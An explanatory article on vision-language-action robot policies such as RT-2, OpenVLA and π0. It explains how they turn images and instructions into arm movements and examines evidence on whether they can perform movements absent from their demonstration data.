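# Vision-language-action robot policies and the behaviours they were never shown

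## What is a vision-language-action policy, and what counts as a new behaviour?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs movements for a robot. In robotics, a policy is any rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. Researchers build a VLA policy from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that is trained on images and text, largely from the web, and answers in text. They then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Google introduced the name in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee credits RT-2 with setting off the current surge of robotics companies and reports that most of their robots run on the same basic architecture.

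The recipe is appealing because no laboratory can show a robot every object, but a VLM's training images from the web already cover a great many of them. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed in *RT-2* that their robot could follow an instruction to move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appears nowhere in the robot's own recordings. They also wrote that the web data had not given the robot the ability to perform new motions. Researchers still dispute how far that limit holds for later policies. Much of the dispute depends on how these policies produce movement and what people mean when they call a behaviour new.

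### How a model that answers questions comes to drive an arm

An ordinary vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and a question ("what is on the counter?") and returns an answer ("an apple and a can"). *OpenVLA* (2024), by Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and colleagues, introduces an openly released policy of the same name and describes the usual structure of a VLM. A visual encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, and a projector converts those lists into input for a language model. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

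A VLA policy uses this machinery to control a robot. In RT-2 the question is "what action should the robot take to", followed by the task. The image comes from the robot's camera, and the answer is a small movement. After the robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the policy answers the same question about the new picture. Lee estimates that moving a can across a counter might take dozens of these rounds. Engineers call this closed-loop control because each movement depends on the outcome of the last. If the can slips, for example, the next image shows where it fell. The loop ends when the policy outputs a stop signal or time runs out.

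The policy has to do all this fast enough to control a moving arm. The largest RT-2 was far too big to run on a computer on board the robot, so Google ran it in the cloud and sent one to three movements per second over the network. OpenVLA produces about six per second on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

Policies also differ in their inputs. OpenVLA receives one image and the instruction, but not earlier images or the arm's joint angles. π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, receives two or three camera images plus the joint angles.

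### Demonstrations, and the rule for copying them

These policies learn from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a task, usually successful, that include what the robot observed and did at each moment. Most are collected by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. RT-2 uses demonstrations that Google collected for an earlier model, and *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators recorded them. The operator stood within sight of the robot and held two virtual-reality remotes. The gripper followed the movement and rotation of a remote, and a joystick drove the robot's base. Software chose which instruction to demonstrate and told the operator how to rearrange the scene first, so that the objects' positions varied.

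The team labelled each run with a sentence such as "open the top drawer" or "place water bottle upright". The 744 different labels cover far fewer kinds of movement. The robot picks things up, sets them down in various places, moves one object near another, stands bottles up or knocks them over, and opens and closes drawers. The team later added a few others, including opening a jar of pistachios and pulling a napkin from a dispenser.

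Behaviour cloning is the name for what comes next: training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations, given what the robot observed at the time. The rule is short enough to write out. Number the demonstrations n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Demonstration n has an instruction i⁽ⁿ⁾ and runs over moments t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At moment t the camera delivered the image xₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ and the robot, under the operator's control, took the action aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾. Let π(a | i, x; θ) stand for the probability that the policy gives to action a when the instruction is i and the images so far are x, with θ standing for all the adjustable parameters of the network. Behaviour cloning searches for the θ that makes this sum as large as possible:

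Σₙ Σₜ log π( aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | i⁽ⁿ⁾, x₀⁽ⁿ⁾ … xₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ ; θ )

The training objective adds up the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the operator's recorded action at every moment of every demonstration. A probability of 1 contributes 0, a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so the sum falls most where the policy gives the recorded action a probability near zero. Researchers usually flip the sign and minimise the result, a loss called the negative log-likelihood.

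Brohan and colleagues define RT-1's aim as maximising the average reward over instructions and starting scenes, where the reward is 1 if the robot carries out the instruction and 0 if it does not. Their training data contain only runs with a reward of 1. The training loss measures how closely the policy's actions match the human operators' actions in the situations recorded in those runs, and does not include the reward.

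### Movements as strings of numbers

RT-2 fits movements into the output of a language model by the most direct route available, which is to spell them. In RT-2, Brohan and colleagues describe each movement with eight quantities. The first is a flag for ending the task. Three give the change in the gripper's position and three the change in its rotation, one for each axis of space, and the last gives the extension of the gripper. The team cut the range of each quantity other than the flag into 256 bins of equal width and replaced the measured value with the number of its bin. One of their examples, which follows the written plan "pick rxbar chocolate" (a snack bar), reads:

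1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

The leading 1 is the flag, and it evidently means "carry on", because the sample runs in the paper all begin with 1 while the robot is still at work. The next three numbers, 128, 124 and 136, are position changes. If, for illustration, the range on each axis ran from −10 to +10 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. Bin 128 would be almost at zero, bin 124 would be a shift of about 3 millimetres in the negative direction, and bin 136 a shift of nearly 7 millimetres in the positive direction. The rotations 121, 158 and 111 work the same way, giving a slight turn about the first axis, a larger turn the opposite way about the second, and a moderate turn about the third. The final 255 sends the gripper to one end of its travel.

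All the position and rotation numbers are changes from where the gripper is now. Lee treats them as target coordinates, which is easier to explain, but the difference matters in practice because a string of changes describes the same small motion wherever the gripper is.

The team built RT-2 from two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already has a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the bin numbers use those tokens. PaLM-E does not, so the team overwrote its 256 least-used tokens with the bins. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software lets the model output only valid action tokens. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The team used what they call co-fine-tuning, which mixes the original web data with the robot data during this further training. Web data made up roughly half of the mixture for PaLI-X and a third for PaLM-E.

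Once movements are tokens, behaviour cloning and ordinary language-model training are the same calculation. The probability of a whole movement is the product of the probabilities of its eight tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so raising the probability of each next token raises the probability of the recorded action. The loss crudely treats the 256 bins as unrelated labels. If the operator's movement fell in bin 124, putting probability on bin 125 reduces the loss no more than putting it on bin 3, although on the illustrative scale above the first would miss by less than a millimetre and the second by almost ten centimetres.

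OpenVLA uses the same scheme with some fixes. It outputs seven numbers per movement. RT-2 spread its bins between the smallest and largest recorded values, but Kim and colleagues used the 1st and 99th percentiles so that one extreme movement in the data cannot widen every bin. Unlike the RT-2 team, they fine-tuned the pretrained VLM on robot data alone.

### Movements drawn from noise

Producing one movement at a time, token by token, works for a slow arm picking up cans but works poorly for laundry, where a two-armed robot may take 50 commands a second. π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) instead outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted in one go. The chunk holds 50 movements, each with up to 18 numbers to cover two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso, for a maximum of 900 numbers. An action expert, a smaller network attached to the VLM, produces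 these numbers as continuous values, without bins. It uses flow matching, which is related to the techniques image generators use to turn random static into pictures.

One number in place of 900 is enough to show how it works. Suppose the operator's recorded movement was 4. Training then goes like this:

1. Draw a random number, the noise. Say it comes out as −1.
2. Choose a point on the straight line between the noise and the movement. Halfway along, the value is 1.5.
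3. Give the network the value 1.5, the fact that it lies halfway, and the observation (images, instruction, joint angles). The right output is the direction of travel from noise to movement, which is 4 − (−1) = 5.
4. Adjust the parameters to shrink the squared difference between the network's output and 5. Then start again with other noise, another point and another recorded moment.

When the robot is working, the software has no recorded movement to aim for. It draws the noise, gets a direction from the trained network, and moves a tenth of the way along it. It then gets a new direction from the new point and repeats this until it has taken ten steps. If the noise is −1 and the direction is 5 each time, each step adds 0.5 and the tenth ends at 4.

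A is the recorded chunk, ε is the noise, and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The mixture at τ is τA + (1 − τ)ε, and the direction to learn is A − ε. Black and colleagues print this direction as ε − A, but that must be a slip, because with their stepping rule it would move the result away from the recorded movement.

Starting from noise helps when operators do the same task differently. Suppose half of them reached around a cup on its left and half on its right. A network trained to predict a single movement under a squared-error penalty would minimise its error by predicting the average, which goes straight into the cup. With flow matching, some draws of noise lead to the left path and others to the right, and few end up in between. Token policies can also represent both paths, since they can give high probability to two separate bins.

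π0 is also economical with its VLM. The large part of the network, a VLM called PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, and only the small action expert runs ten times. The whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The robot then carries out the first 16 or 25 movements of the chunk, which lasts 0.8 or 0.5 seconds depending on the type of robot, and the software discards the rest and starts afresh. During that half-second or so no new image influences what the arm does.

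The squared error in step 4 differs from the log-probability in the behaviour-cloning formula, but both train the network towards the distribution of actions that operators took given what the robot observed. The recorded movements are still the only training target.

| | RT-2 | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | June 2024 | October 2024 |
| Backbone | PaLI-X or PaLM-E | Prismatic (Llama 2 with the SigLIP and DINOv2 image encoders) | PaliGemma, plus an action expert |
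| Parameters | 5 or 55 billion (PaLI-X); 12 billion (PaLM-E) | 7 billion | 3.3 billion, of which the action expert has 0.3 billion |
| Robot data | About 130,000 demonstrations, one type of robot | 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many laboratories' robots | About 10,000 hours from 7 robot set-ups, plus public datasets |
| Action output | One movement at a time, as 8 tokens | One movement at a time, as 7 tokens | A chunk of 50 movements, by flow matching |

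All three now have successors. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a second generation of its Gemini Robotics models in July 2026, and π0.5 followed π0 in 2025. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) cites newer open policies such as GR00T N1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

### Five ways for a task to be new

A robot arm at a kitchen counter might learn from demonstrations of picking up cans, apples, cups and a sponge, placing them on the counter or on a plate, and opening drawers. Someone may then ask it to do a task that the demonstrations don't contain. How hard that task is depends on what the demonstrations lack.

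The robot might be asked to pick up a thermos flask, which its data never included, from a counter with a patterned cloth on it. This is a *new appearance*, meaning that the objects, the background or the wording are unfamiliar but a demonstrated movement still works. The robot can close its gripper around the upright flask just as it did around the cans. "Grab me the apple" is also a new appearance if the labels only used "pick".

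A *new arrangement* combines familiar objects and instructions in a layout or pairing that the demonstrations did not include. For example, the apple may have been to the left of the can in every demonstration, but today it is to the right. Or the operators may have fully opened the drawer whenever it was half open, but today the instruction is to pick up the can beside it. In both cases, the robot needs to choose differently among the movements it already has.

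"Put the apple in the drawer" is a *new combination* because people demonstrated opening drawers, picking up apples and setting things down, but never the whole task. A policy that could string these skills together would manage it. Brohan and colleagues tested RT-1 on a mild form of this. Their "unseen tasks" paired skills and objects that each appeared in the training data, but not together.

The instruction "wipe the counter with the sponge" calls for a *new movement*, a motion or type of contact found nowhere in the robot data. The words are plain, the sponge is familiar, and picking it up poses no special problem, but the data contain no examples of pressing down and sweeping sideways without losing contact. Brohan and colleagues meant this kind of new behaviour when they described RT-2's limits.

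The last case is a *new robot body*, where the tasks stay the same but the robot changes. If the new arm has longer links and a three-fingered hand, for example, the instruction "pick up the apple" is the same and the scene is similar, but the arm needs different control commands to do it. When Brohan and colleagues trained RT-1 only on grasping data from another make of arm, it completed none of the test tasks on their own robot.

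These boundaries are not always clear. A full can looks the same as an empty one and has the same name, but needs a firmer grip. Wiping may not be wholly absent from a large dataset either, since an operator who drags a can along the counter while setting it down has recorded a similar motion. Whether a movement is "in the data" therefore depends partly on how closely anyone has looked. Task counts do not help much. RT-1 counts each of its 744 instructions as a task, and 337 of them are instructions to move one object near another. π0's data cover only 68 tasks by its makers' count, but one of them, clearing a table, includes many kinds of dishes, cutlery and rubbish.

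Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) give a more formal classification in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate", change one thing, and check which of three elements this affects: the opening image, the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. Their taxonomy has 22 axes. In its terms, a new appearance changes the image or the instruction but not the expert's actions, while the other four kinds all change the actions.

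The scheme does not account for whether the altered actions occur elsewhere in the training data. Moving the carrot a hand's breadth to the left changes what an expert would do, and so does replacing "pick bottle" with "rotate bottle". For a policy trained on thousands of reaches and no rotations, these are very different changes. Gao and colleagues compare with a single base task because it is hard to say what counts as new relative to a huge dataset. That is reasonable, but judging whether a movement is new to the policy still requires comparing it with the whole dataset.

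So saying that a policy "generalises" means little without naming the kind of novelty. Gao and colleagues call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", and its terms can mislead. In OpenVLA's tests, "motion generalization" refers to familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and orientations, which is closer to a new arrangement than to the new movements a newcomer would expect. Black and colleagues list paper-towel replacement among tasks that require "new motions", and the movements may well have been new to the base model. But they first fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of that task, so the trial was not zero-shot, the term for a task attempted with no demonstration of it and no further training on it.

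New movements have also received less attention than the other kinds. Gao and colleagues chart fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies against 17 of their 22 axes, but not against "action verbs", the axis that covers a change from "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle".

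## What did RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 do with things they had not been shown?

The RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 papers all report tests on real robots in which the policies coped with things missing from the demonstrations. Most trials changed how the scene looked or how the request was worded, and only a few needed the arm to move in a way that no operator had recorded.

Brohan and colleagues ran the most trials, about 6,000 across RT-2 and the older policies they compared with it. In some, they tested instructions from the robot data, then moved on to unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. In others, they gave instructions that the robot could follow correctly only by using knowledge from the web. RT-1 is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same demonstrations but was not built on a VLM, though it is also far smaller, with 35 million parameters. Size alone did not help, since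 a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that skipped web pretraining averaged only 9% success on the unfamiliar cases.

### New objects, rooms and wordings

On familiar tasks, RT-2 was about as good as its predecessor, RT-1. On RT-1's test suite of over 200 instructions, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of trials, and the two main versions of RT-2 in 91% and 93%. The objects' positions, the time of day and the robot's position varied even in these trials.

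The unfamiliar cases came in easier and harder versions. The harder objects were stranger or more awkward to grip, such as a chew toy, an egg separator and a wristwatch. The harder backgrounds combined more varied surfaces with new objects. The easier setting was a kitchen sink, and the harder one was an office desk with monitors.

| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
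|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New room, kitchen sink | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New room, office desk | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

The headline result, 62% against 32%, is an unweighted average of six conditions whose results varied widely. At the office desk, both versions of RT-2 failed about two-thirds of the time, although most of the instructions there were ordinary ones such as "pick apple" or "move coke can near stapler". An unfamiliar scene could evidently disrupt movements that the robot made reliably in its own kitchen.

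The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because the team ran each instruction only one to five times and RT-1 did better on the "harder" objects than on the "easier" ones. The PaLM-E version may also have had an advantage, because its VLM had already trained on robot images, used for planning questions, that can resemble the test scenes. Those images did not include the low-level actions that the trials measured.

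To test web knowledge, Brohan and colleagues looked for tasks that would need both the web data and the robot's experience, then sorted them into three groups. The tests therefore sample what the team thought RT-2 might gain from the web, which is narrower than what a person at home might ask for. Each policy attempted each of the 38 instructions five times, and the policies took turns in the same conditions so that none got an easier scene.

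| Success rate (%) | Example instruction | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X | RT-2 from PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "move coke can near 3" | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning | "move banana near the smallest number" | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Recognising people | "move coke can to person with glasses" | 20 | 53 | 43 |
| Average | | 17 | 60 | 40 |

This is strong evidence that knowledge from the web influenced the robot's behaviour. Some instructions were in Spanish, French or German, and one was to take a cup to "a search engine", meaning a logo. But all 38 instructions were either to pick something up or to bring an object to a place. To move a banana "near the sum of two plus one", the policy has to work out that the answer is three and find the 3, but the arm then does the same thing as when it moves an apple near a can. One instruction was to "push coke can on top of heart", but the robot could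 also do this by carrying the can there.

Brohan and colleagues had expected this. Before giving the results, they wrote that they did not expect the transfer to produce new robotic motions, but did expect concepts, relations and nouns to carry over.

The next advance in data came from pooling recordings from many laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) introduced a public collection of more than a million recorded runs on 22 types of robot, assembled by 21 institutions. The same collaboration trained RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, on about 350,000 runs. A year later, Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on nearly three times as many runs from the growing collection and used RT-2-X as their main baseline.

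Their main test used a WidowX arm at a kitchen sink, which they rebuilt from one in the training data. Each policy attempted 17 tasks ten times each from the same starting positions, and some tasks allowed half marks. OpenVLA scored 70.6% and RT-2-X 50.6%. Two policies without a pretrained VLM, RT-1-X and Octo, scored about 20%. Adding up the scores for each task gives this breakdown:

| What changed | Tasks | OpenVLA | RT-2-X |
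|---|---|---|---|
| Looks: backgrounds, clutter, colours ("visual") | 5 | 87% | 52% |
| Positions, heights and orientations ("motion") | 2 | 60% | 55% |
| Sizes and shapes ("physical") | 3 | 77% | 27% |
| Unseen target objects and instructions ("semantic") | 4 | 36% | 39% |
| Which of two objects to handle ("language grounding") | 3 | 90% | 85% |

OpenVLA did worse than RT-2-X only on the semantic tasks. On the project's web page, *OpenVLA: An Open-Source Vision-Language-Action Model*, the team says this is because RT-2-X had more web data and, unlike OpenVLA, kept training on it alongside the robot data. That is plausible, but the evidence here is weak. The gap at the sink is one point out of 40. The page's example is the Taylor Swift instruction, which RT-2-X managed in three trials out of five and OpenVLA in two. There were three celebrity photographs, so a policy that always carried the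 can to one of them at random would succeed about a third of the time.

The size of OpenVLA's lead elsewhere is also doubtful, because RT-2-X was trained on flawed data. In the dataset that includes the sink, every recording began with an action of all zeros, so a policy that faithfully learned to reproduce the recordings would often output no movement and freeze. Kim and colleagues deleted these first actions before training OpenVLA. They could not retrain RT-2-X because it is proprietary, so they used its second most likely action in place of its first. This helped a lot, but they thought it still left RT-2-X worse off than training on clean data would have.

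The two policies were closer on Google's own robot, where OpenVLA succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and RT-2-X in 47. All of that difference comes from the familiar tasks, such as picking up a Coke can. On the seven unfamiliar tasks, each policy succeeded in 29 of 35 trials.

π0's base model, before any fine-tuning, met new appearances only in passing. Black and colleagues tested it on five tasks that were all in its training data. The hardest version of table clearing did include some objects that the robot data lacked. The scores measure task progress, the share of a task's steps completed, and Black and colleagues give them in their launch post. The base model scored 100% for folding a T-shirt that started out flat, 97% for clearing an easy table, 88% for the harder table, 79% for bagging groceries and 75% for taking toast out of a toaster.

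OpenVLA scored zero on all five tasks even after it was retrained on the same recordings. Black and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA producing actions one at a time instead of in chunks. They also trained it for far fewer steps than the full π0, but a π0 trained for the same number of steps still beat it.

### New layouts and new combinations

The original demonstrations at the sink began with the gripper directly above the object. Kim and colleagues started OpenVLA from a fixed point in all but one sink task, so the arm first had to move sideways. Recordings from other kitchens included such reaches. OpenVLA scored 7.5 out of 10 for lifting an aubergine from unfamiliar positions, which suggests that it could apply what it learned from those recordings.

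With the plate at its usual height, OpenVLA put a carrot on it in eight trials out of ten. With the plate raised, OpenVLA scored 4.5 out of ten, even though it could now earn half marks for touching the plate with the carrot. RT-2-X's score rose from 1 to 4.5. With only ten trials per task, neither change shows much about the effect of height alone, but both policies were clearly unreliable at a simple adjustment.

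The clearest test of a new combination was on Google's robot, where the demonstrations showed apples moving *near* a plate but never *onto* one. RT-2-X and OpenVLA each put the apple on the plate in four trials out of five, while RT-1-X and Octo never did. The result is less striking for OpenVLA than it looks, because its training data also included a different arm, the WidowX, doing a very similar task, "put carrot on plate".

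When Google launched RT-2, it described the policy's abilities more broadly than the paper did. Vanhoucke (2023) wrote in *Speaking robot* that RT-2 had an idea of how to throw away rubbish "even though it's never been trained to take that action". RT-2 had not been trained on that instruction, but its robot data did include picking up objects and placing them in receptacles, so binning a crisp packet would combine known movements in a new way. The post gives no success rate for throwing away rubbish, and the paper's lists of unfamiliar instructions include no such task. In the paper, Brohan and colleagues made the narrower claim that RT-2 could use its existing skills in new ways.

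### New movements

RT-2's clearest failures came when a task called for a skill that the data lacked. Brohan and colleagues report that it seemed to perform poorly at four things:

- grasping an object by a particular part, such as its handle
- movements beyond the robot data, such as wiping with a towel or using tools
- dexterous or precise movements, such as folding a towel
- reasoning through several layers of indirection

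Only the last of these involves reasoning about the request. The other three concern what the gripper does on contact, including things a VLM can describe well in words. In one demonstration, the team told RT-2 that someone needed to hammer a nail and asked which object might be useful. A version trained to write a short plan before acting chose a rock and picked it up. Web text teaches this kind of choice. The published pictures end with the rock in the gripper and don't show the robot swinging it.

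Other failures came from Language Table, a separate set-up where an arm pushes blocks around a flat surface. Each command is two numbers that set how far the arm moves along the table in each direction. A small version of RT-2 still succeeded in 90% of simulated trials, against 72% to 77% for three older policies. On the real table it could push a ketchup bottle to a blue cube, although only the cube had been in its training data.

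The team then tried a pen and a banana. The arm went to the right object both times, but the pen rolled off the table, and the arm pushed the banana far from its centre of mass. Like the ketchup test, these tests combined a new object with a familiar kind of push. But a pen needs gentler or more carefully placed contact than a block, so the policy had to produce a new movement as well as recognise a new object.

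Brohan and colleagues believed that the limit came from their dataset, which did not vary enough in skills. They suggested that more varied data on pushing might improve the handling of pens and bananas, and that videos of people might be a source of new skills, but they tested neither idea. Their explanation could mean that adding recordings of wiping would teach a robot to wipe, which is presumably true because behaviour cloning copies the actions in its data. It could also mean, more interestingly, that recordings of many other skills would let the robot wipe without ever seeing wiping. A single dataset with a narrow range of skills could not show whether that is so.

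Brohan and colleagues had described this limit in 2022, when they wrote that RT-1 could handle new instructions only as combinations of concepts it had seen, and could not yet produce a completely new motion. RT-2's largest version had more than 1,500 times as many parameters and was built on a vision-language model trained on web data, but the RT-2 paper reported the same restriction on movement.

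Lifting a roll of white tape required something like a new movement from OpenVLA. Both OpenVLA and RT-2-X had learned to lift many other objects, but a ring has to be gripped by its side, so their habit of aiming for an object's centre fails. OpenVLA lifted the tape once in ten trials and RT-2-X never did. According to Kim and colleagues, most policies struggle to grasp a ring and often move the gripper straight into the hole in the middle.

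When the OpenVLA team wanted a substantially different movement, they recorded demonstrations of it first. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 70 demonstrations of sweeping small objects into a dustpan with a brush. It then earned 58% of the available points, against 35% for Diffusion Policy, which learned from those demonstrations alone. The result is useful to someone who wants a working robot, but it doesn't show whether OpenVLA could have swept anything before fine-tuning.

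The same is true of the tasks that Black and colleagues present as new for π0. They chose five that they describe as needing "entirely new behaviors" and graded them by their distance from the earlier training data:

| Task | What was unfamiliar | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | Little, since the data included clearing dishes | Easy |
| Fold a towel | Little, since the data included folding shirts | Easy |
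| Put a plastic container in a microwave | The microwave | Between easy and hard |
| Replace a paper towel roll | The roll and its holder | Hard |
| Pack items into a drawer | No similar task on that robot | Hard |

The π0 team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task. With one hour of demonstrations of the microwave task, π0 clearly beat the other methods, but with five hours it performed about the same as they did. Training on other tasks had saved some recording time, but methods without that training could catch up given enough recordings of the task itself. As the team had expected, the earlier training helped less on tasks that were less like its data.

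Black and colleagues then tried seven long jobs, such as folding a whole basket of laundry. Four were not in the earlier training: clearing a real lunch table, assembling a cardboard box, packing a takeaway box and putting eggs in a carton. Fine-tuning in this project used anywhere from 5 hours of data to 100 or more, depending on the task. The fine-tuned policy earned over half the available points on every job.

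The π0 team wrote that their results implied "some zero-shot capabilities" in the base model, but that complex tasks needed fine-tuning on high-quality data. Some tasks remained unreliable even after fine-tuning, and the team could not predict how much data, or what kind, would make a task work nearly every time. They also left open how much a policy gains from training on data from very different tasks and robots.

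### New robot bodies

The original evaluations did not test any of the three policies on an unfamiliar robot without further training. RT-2 ran on the same type of robot used to collect its demonstrations, and its smaller Language Table version was trained on recordings made for that set-up. OpenVLA's training data included both the WidowX and Google robots used in its tests.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA for two new set-ups with a Franka arm, using 10 to 150 demonstrations of each task. It averaged 67% success across six tabletop tasks, against 49% for Diffusion Policy. OpenVLA did better mainly when several objects were present and the instruction determined which one to handle. When pouring corn into a pot under familiar conditions, Diffusion Policy succeeded every time and OpenVLA half the time. OpenVLA's original training data included Franka recordings from other laboratories,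 so the arm was not entirely new to it.

π0's drawer task is a partial case of the same thing. Black and colleagues rated it as hard because their data had nothing similar for the Franka, though drawer opening is common in public robot datasets. Again they fine-tuned π0 before testing it.

### Why these trials could not settle the question of new movements

The claim that web pretraining adds no new motions began as an expectation, and the direct support for it in RT-2's paper is a list of things the robot did badly. Brohan and colleagues give no trial counts for that list, so a reader cannot tell whether RT-2 failed to wipe a table in 50 attempts or in three, or how close it came.

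RT-2's office-desk test was a better opportunity to look for untrained behaviours. Seven of its 31 instructions use verbs outside the trained skills, such as "push coke can to the left" and "point at sponge". Pointing may need little more than stopping a reach before the gripper closes, and pushing has something in common with knocking an object over, but the labelled skills did not cover the contact, or lack of contact, that these instructions required. The paper gives only one score per version of RT-2 for the whole desk, 35% and 33%, so the robot could have failed all seven instructions or managed most of them.

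Black and colleagues tested the base π0 model without fine-tuning on the long jobs, four of which were absent from its earlier training. They report that earlier training plus fine-tuning did best across the board, but they do not separately discuss the untuned model's scores on the four new jobs, the scores most relevant to undemonstrated behaviour.

Even the claim that a task was new is hard to check. In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues say that box assembly and takeaway packing were not in the pre-training data. In their launch post, published the same month, they list both among the tasks in their dataset. The post's list may include tasks recorded for fine-tuning, but they do not explain the difference.

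The post also describes "emergent strategies" in table clearing. The fine-tuned robot sometimes stacked several dishes and carried them to the bin together, or shook the rubbish off a plate before putting the plate away. The policy was combining movements in a way nobody had demonstrated if no operator had ever done this, but it was copying the operators if they did it now and then. Black and colleagues do not report which it was, and finding out would have meant searching the recordings.

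## Why does web pretraining carry over objects and words but not movements?

From web pages, a network can learn what a sponge looks like, what people use it for and which words go with it. But web pages almost never record the commands that would make a particular robot arm wipe with one. A VLA policy therefore has to learn from its robot data how to turn a request it can interpret into a movement of the arm. RT-2's web data contained about a billion image-text pairs, while its robot data contained about 130,000 demonstrations of a few kitchen skills, which did not include wiping.

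### Following "wipe the table" through the network

Suppose someone puts RT-2 in front of a table with a cloth and a spill on it and types "wipe the table". The network turns each word into a list of numbers, and web training has already made the list for "wipe" similar to the one for "clean". It also turns each patch of the camera image into numbers, and web captions have made patches that show cloth easy to tell from patches that show wood. The network can combine the two to locate the table, the cloth and the spill, all using what it learned from the web. If asked to describe the task in a sentence, it could probably produce a sensible one, such as "pick up the cloth, press it on the spill and rub".

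To produce an action, the model has to output eight numbers. The number 124 appears all over web text, in prices, page numbers and street addresses, but none of those uses connects it to moving a gripper 3 millimetres in one direction. The model can learn that connection only from the demonstrations, and only for the situations that the operators recorded.

Many of those recordings show a gripper above a small object going down, closing and lifting. RT-2 might therefore reach for the cloth and pick it up correctly. To wipe, it would then have to lower the cloth to the table and slide it sideways while pressing down. No demonstration contains that sequence, so training never raised its probability. The arm will still do something, because the software accepts only action tokens. It will most likely do what usually followed a grasp in the data, such as lifting the cloth higher or setting it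 down. This fits the RT-2 team's report that the robot seemed to wipe poorly.

Pressing is harder still, because none of RT-2's eight quantities is a force. To press, an operator has to steer the gripper towards a point slightly below the surface, so that the arm pushes against the table. The right depth depends on the arm, the cloth and the table. A cleaning guide may include the words "press firmly", but it won't give the depth for this arm.

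The same mechanism explains RT-2's successes. An unfamiliar object such as a chew toy resembles other small, graspable things in the network's internal representation, so the policy produces the movement that the demonstrations paired with those things, which is usually the right one. But the demonstrated instructions closest to "wipe" are to pick up, place or move something, and those movements are wrong for wiping.

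### What RT-2's ablation measured

Brohan and colleagues tested the value of the web data with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. They trained a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 in three ways: from scratch, from the web-trained VLM using only robot data, and from the web-trained VLM using both robot and web data (co-fine-tuning). They didn't train the 55-billion-parameter version from scratch because the smaller one had done so badly when trained that way.

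| Success rate (%) | 5B, from scratch | 5B, robot data only | 5B, co-fine-tuned | 55B, robot data only | 55B, co-fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, easier | 0 | 24 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| New objects, harder | 10 | 38 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 46 | 79 | 67 | 75 | 96 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 0 | 50 | 29 | 38 | 48 |
| New room, kitchen sink | 0 | 36 | 44 | 57 | 63 |
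| New room, office desk | 0 | 23 | 24 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 9 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 63 |

Starting from the web-trained VLM made by far the largest difference, 33 points on average. Keeping the web data in the mixture added 11 points for the large model and only 2 for the small one. That 2-point average combines a large gain on the easier new objects with losses on both kinds of new background. With so few runs per instruction, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

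The most informative result about movement is the from-scratch policy's 46% success rate on the easier backgrounds, where the instructions mostly named familiar things such as an orange can or a sponge. A network with no web training could evidently learn to pick things up, but it failed almost completely when the object or the room was new. Web pretraining added the ability to connect unfamiliar sights with familiar movements.

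The ablation cannot show whether web pretraining helps with new movements, because its trials were mostly picking and placing. Comparing the versions on wiping, pouring or hammering would have been a better test. The team also left familiar tasks out of the ablation, so the table doesn't show how well the from-scratch policy performed the movements it was trained on.

MOO, one of the older policies in the RT-2 comparison, used a VLM only to find the target object and mark it with a single coloured pixel. A policy of the RT-1 type then did the moving. MOO beat RT-1 on new objects, with success rates of 58% and 48%, but did worse than RT-1 at the office desk (3%) and on familiar tasks (75%). A VLM that only locates the target can therefore supply some of the benefit with new objects.

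### How learning to move can damage what the web taught

Training on robot data changes the VLM's parameters, which also store its knowledge of objects and words, and the behaviour-cloning loss does nothing to preserve knowledge that the demonstrations don't use. If the drink in the recordings is always a can of Coke, the network can lose its ability to recognise other drinks without increasing the loss. Brohan and colleagues gave this as their reason for co-fine-tuning, which keeps web examples in the training data so that forgetting the old knowledge does increase the loss.

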